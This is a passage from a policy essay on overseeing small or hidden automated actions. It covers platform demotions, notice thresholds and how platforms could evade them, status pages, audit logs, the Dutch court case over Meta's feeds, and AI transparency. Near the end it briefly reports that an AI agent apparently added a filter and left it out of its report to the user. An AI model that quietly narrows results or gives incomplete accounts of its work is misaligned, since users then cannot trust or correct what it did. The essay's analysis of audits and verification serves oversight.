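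Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A job applicant could use it if an employer rejected them on the basis of a ranking. But if software moved an applicant from 10th to 40th place and no recruiter ever considered them, the applicant would first have to argue that the employer had made a decision. The SCHUFA judgment supports that argument by analogy, since the court treated a score as a decision when others relied on it heavily. However, lawmakers postponed the rules defining high-risk systems to December 2027, so it is doubtful that Article 86 will be much use before then.

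Neither Article 14 nor Article 86 would help the supplier with 40 reviews, because buying boxes is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

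## What kinds of oversight could fit continuous action?

To challenge an automated act, a person has to know that it happened, who did it, which rule the operator applied and how much harm the act caused, and then get a remedy. No single proposal for overseeing graded or invisible acts covers all five steps, and operators could evade most of the proposals.

### Notice above a threshold

Lawmakers could require a platform to notify an author only when a penalty exceeds a set size or lasts longer than a set time. For example, an author whose post lost 5% of its score would get no notice, but one whose post lost 60% would learn who had cut it and under which rule. This covers the first three steps without sending users a flood of trivial notices.

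The main weakness is that the platform chooses the size of the penalty. Suppose notice starts at a 30% cut in a post's score.

| What the platform does | Total effect on the score | Must it notify the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies one 30% penalty | 30% lower | Yes |
| Applies one 25% penalty | 25% lower | No |
| Applies two 25% penalties under different rules | 44% lower | No, if each penalty counts separately |
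| Applies four 25% penalties | 68% lower | No, if each penalty counts separately |
| Hides the post from a quarter of viewers | 25% lower on average | No, if the rule uses the average |

The last case is realistic because Facebook already personalises some demotions. It makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it", according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. The size of its other demotions can depend on the confidence level of its software's predictions and how often the author has broken the rules.

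A time limit has the same weakness. If a platform must give notice after seven days, it can penalise an account for six days, stop for a day and start again.

Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by adding penalties together. A penalty that multiplies the score by *m* would count as −ln *m*, so that successive penalties add up correctly. On this scale, the 30% threshold is 0.357. One 25% penalty counts as 0.288, which is below the threshold, and two count as 0.575, which is above it. But a platform could still apply a single 25% penalty to a million authors without telling any of them. If views fell in proportion, the authors would together lose as many views as if the platform had banned 250,000 of them.

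Leerssen suggests separating notice from the other safeguards. A platform could send a bare notice of every demotion, even where a full explanation or an appeal would be too costly or would reveal too much. Even small penalties would then no longer be secret. Proportional penalties would remain a problem, because they affect almost every post.

### Status pages

A status page lists a user's current restrictions in one place. After taking over Twitter, Elon Musk promised one that would show users whether they had been shadowbanned, why, and how to appeal (Fortune, 2023). Four large platforms now offer part of this, according to Instagram's help page, TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), YouTube's enforcement FAQ, and X's list of enforcement options.

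| Platform | What it shows the author | What the author may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Whether it may recommend a professional account's content to strangers | How many readers a restriction costs |
| TikTok | Why a video cannot appear in the "For You" feed, with an appeal | The explanation itself, which is in an analytics menu that users must first switch on |
| YouTube | An email and an appeal if it age-restricts a video or takes it out of suggested videos | A lower place in recommendations |
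| X | A label and an appeal if it limits a post for breaking its rules | Limits that have other causes |

None of these documents guarantees notice of every demotion. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* lists several causes of reduced reach besides rule-breaking, including quality ranking, spam detection and experiments that X runs constantly. It doesn't mention notifying users when an experiment affects their posts.

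X's downloadable list of labels fills part of this gap, but X is still testing it on a random group of accounts at least a year old, as Social Media Today reported in August. The sample file in Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker* (2026) shows that two posts got the spam label but not which two, so the user cannot check whether X was right. The file covered July and X compiled it on 8 August, which was too late to help with a current restriction.

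Instagram's Account Status page has existed in its current form since 2023. It lists posts that went against the recommendation guidelines, but The Markup's *What to Do If You Think You've Been Shadowbanned on Instagram* (2024) found that it does not give the complete picture. In *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency*, Carolina Are (2026) asked 100 people who post pole dancing content whether Account Status notifications had improved their experience. 65% said no, 25% said maybe and 10% said yes. When asked about the appeals, 72% said no and 6% said yes.

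Most participants were glad to know about a restriction but found the reasons too vague to act on. They had to check the page themselves, and some waited weeks for an answer to an appeal. Instagram also flagged some posts again after clearing them. One participant could not submit an appeal until about five days after each flag, and then usually got no reply.

The participants came largely through the researcher's own Instagram account and a clothing brand for pole dancers, and they post the kind of content that Instagram often restricts, so the percentages do not describe Instagram users in general. But the complaints show how a status page can inform users of a restriction and still fail to provide a remedy.

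Leerssen also proposes giving authors more detailed data on how people find their posts. Suppose an author's views from followers stay at 400 per post, while views from recommendations fall from 600 to 5. The author would have good evidence that the platform had stopped recommending the posts. But a 20% fall in views from recommendations would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

### Logs for regulators and auditors

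A platform could log every penalty and every change to its ranking formula, and open the log to a regulator or independent auditor. The entry for each penalty would list the post, the rule, the classifier's score, the multiplier and the dates. The auditor could then rerun the ranking for a sample of viewers with and without the penalty. This would show where the post would have ranked in those feeds without the penalty, but not how many readers it would have gained as people shared it.

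Facebook publishes a log of changes to its demotion rules, but the log's gaps show why voluntary logging is not enough. In October 2024, Facebook disclosed in the log that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022, and admitted that this change had been "missing from the change log" (Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*). The log also omits the multipliers, so readers could not tell from it whether Facebook had doubled a penalty.

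Facebook has removed some rules from its published list but still reduces the reach of the content they covered. In October 2023 Meta removed the guideline on borderline content because it had moved to "a personalized ranking approach". In July 2025 it removed 14 guidelines. One of these, which covered comments that people were likely to report or hide, was removed for the same reason. A log of official demotions alone would miss such cases, so the log has to cover the ranking formula as well.

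A legal duty to publish regular code updates would be harder to abandon than a voluntary promise. In January 2026 Musk promised to republish X's code every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). He had also promised regular updates when X released part of its code in 2023, but they did not follow.

Even a complete log becomes less informative as more of the ranking moves into a trained model. According to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the 2023 code contained hundreds of hand-designed features. A log could record the removal of any one of them. But retraining a model changes a vast number of internal values at once, and a log entry giving the date would not explain the effect on any author. The auditor would have to run the old and new versions on the same posts and compare the results.

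Auditors would also have to look for missing entries. If a platform left 1% of its penalties out of the log, an auditor who found a random sample of 300 penalised posts without using the log would have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A regulator can use a log to establish who acted, under which rule and, roughly, with what effect. The main weakness is that the author still learns nothing unless the regulator or the platform tells them. The regulator also needs the staff and skills to use the log, and Leerssen warns that regulators' technical capacity is limited.

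### Statistical duties

Regulators could instead require platforms to test the results of their systems regularly and correct any system that fails. This suits systems that make too many small choices for anyone to review each one. Leerssen notes that a recommender system may make hundreds of recommendations to one person in a day, so the overall pattern of its recommendations usually matters more than a full explanation of each one.

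To measure mistakes, a regulator could require platforms to have independent reviewers check a sample of demoted posts. YouTube already sends a sample of viewed videos to reviewers to estimate what share of all views go to videos that break its rules. If reviewers examined 1,000 demoted posts and found that 100 did not fit the rule for demotion, the error rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 12%. This would reveal mistakes that no author had noticed. Reviewers can be wrong too, and YouTube acknowledges that its own confidence intervals do not account for the quality of its reviewers' decisions.

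Another test would compare the penalty's effect on different groups, such as speakers of two languages. If views varied as much as in the earlier examples, a platform that randomly exempted 10,000 posts from each group and penalised another 10,000 from each could detect a difference of about 5% between the groups. No author could detect a difference that small from their own posts.

These tests can show that a group has lost reach and by how much, and the platform can then correct the system for the whole group. But individuals don't get a ruling or a remedy from the tests. A system could pass while sharply reducing one journalist's reach, because a single account barely affects a group's average. Someone also has to choose the groups, and platforms may not know their users' ethnicity or politics. If the platform knew the test dates, it could relax its penalties on those days, so the tests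 would have to run continuously or without warning.

### Letting readers leave the ranked feed

Readers who can switch to a chronological feed can avoid many demotions without having to prove any of them. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what they want. Facebook and Instagram had such an option, but it was hard to find, and both apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section.

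In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator (Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam and asked for an urgent ruling before the Dutch election of 29 October.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour on 2 October. It held that someone who moves to another section of an app has not deliberately chosen to go back to profiling. Making users choose again each time caused "choice fatigue" and broke the DSA's rules on manipulative design and recommender systems. The court ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in Reels, the short-video section of both services. Meta had two weeks to comply,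 after which it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta objected that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should end after the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until 31 December, so the election took place before Meta had made the changes.

Meta introduced a choice of feeds on 6 January 2026, but technical problems delayed it until at least mid-March for about 4% of users. Most Dutch users could now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*.

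One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, though it planned to contest that finding in separate proceedings. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, because the old limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply. Meta would owe that amount only after 100 days of violations. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It also wanted a clearer control than the small arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app, but the court considered the arrow clear enough.

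In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The court will examine how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. If Meta wins, it may be able to restore the old design, according to DSA Observatory.

The ruling helps readers much more than authors, because a reader who switches to a chronological feed of accounts they follow escapes the ranking at once, while a demoted author regains only the followers who switch. Suppose a post would normally reach 600 followers and 400 strangers, and a platform halves both audiences, leaving 500 views. Then 10% of these people switch to the chronological feed and read as much as before.

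| Views from | Before anyone switches | After 10% switch |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 300 | 330 |
| Strangers | 200 | 180 |
| Total | 500 | 510 |

The author recovers only 10 of the 500 lost views. If the platform had restricted the post only among strangers, the author would lose another 20 views, because the strangers who switched would no longer receive recommendations. Switching may not undo a penalty among followers either, because X can penalize a post by removing it from the chronological "Following" feed as well as from "For You".

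User control also gives authors no notice, explanation or chance to appeal, and it works only if readers use it. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on several questions, including how often people change such settings.

### Visible limits and public rules for AI models

An AI developer can make visible fallback the default, as Anthropic did after the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The user then learns what happened and who did it, and can also learn which rule applied if the message is specific. With that information, the user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, which is often a better remedy than an appeal. The main weakness is that a developer can call a hidden change an ordinary adjustment and show no message.

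Forethought proposes that companies publicly pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would have good grounds to report it. Companies would also have to disclose any conditional intervention prominently, which Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 did not do.

Forethought also suggests publishing rules for the whole system that answers users, not just for the model. A company could declare that its existing rules for the model also cover everything it adds to the model, or it could write a separate "system spec". Either would address the gap Forethought saw in the Fable 5 case. Such documents make a broken promise easier to name and criticise, but they do not help users detect one. Forethought calls the protection "rather weak" until outsiders can verify compliance.

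### Verifying what answered

Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answers, so verification has to cover hidden instructions, steering vectors and fine-tuned additions as well as the model's name.

An outside tester could send the same requests to the public service and to a reference copy of the system, and compare the answers. This works well for a change that affects everyone but badly for a targeted one. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, a tester would need to send about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and one poor answer would not prove that the safeguard had caused it. Testers would do better to focus on subjects where the developer has a reason to interfere, but they could still miss a restriction aimed at one customer.

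The developer's servers could also attach a signed receipt to each answer. The receipt would contain a digital fingerprint of the model and of every instruction or addition in use, which an auditor could compare with an approved list. A secret steering vector would change the fingerprint. The user would not learn from the receipt how much worse the vector made the answer, but an auditor who could run the model with and without the vector could measure the difference. The method fails if the developer can forge the receipt or leave a component out of it, so outsiders would have to inspect the hardware and software that produce it.

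### Reports of what an agent changed or left out

For an AI agent, the most useful report would list the choices that narrowed the result. In the earlier example of the 200 suppliers, the report would show the manager the two rules the agent used to drop 170 of them, and the best supplier each rule excluded. The manager would see the cheaper firm and could remove the rule on reviews before paying.

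A report of this kind covers the first three steps, and the excluded offer provides the baseline for the fourth. The manager reads the report before the payment, which also makes a remedy easy. The supplier doesn't receive a copy, so it gains only if the manager acts on the report.

The agent should not be the only author of the report, because it can leave out the change that matters, as Claude apparently did with Keeper's rule on skin tone. Separate software could compare the files before and after the task and list every filter the agent added. It could also rerun the task with each filter removed in turn and list the ones that changed the result first, so that the user doesn't have to read through hundreds of harmless edits.

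That works for code and shortlists, where a filter leaves a trace and someone can run the task again. It works less well for a written summary, because an agent can weaken a warning by choosing a milder word without adding any rule that software could find. A user who needed to rely on the summary would have to check a sample of its statements against the original documents.
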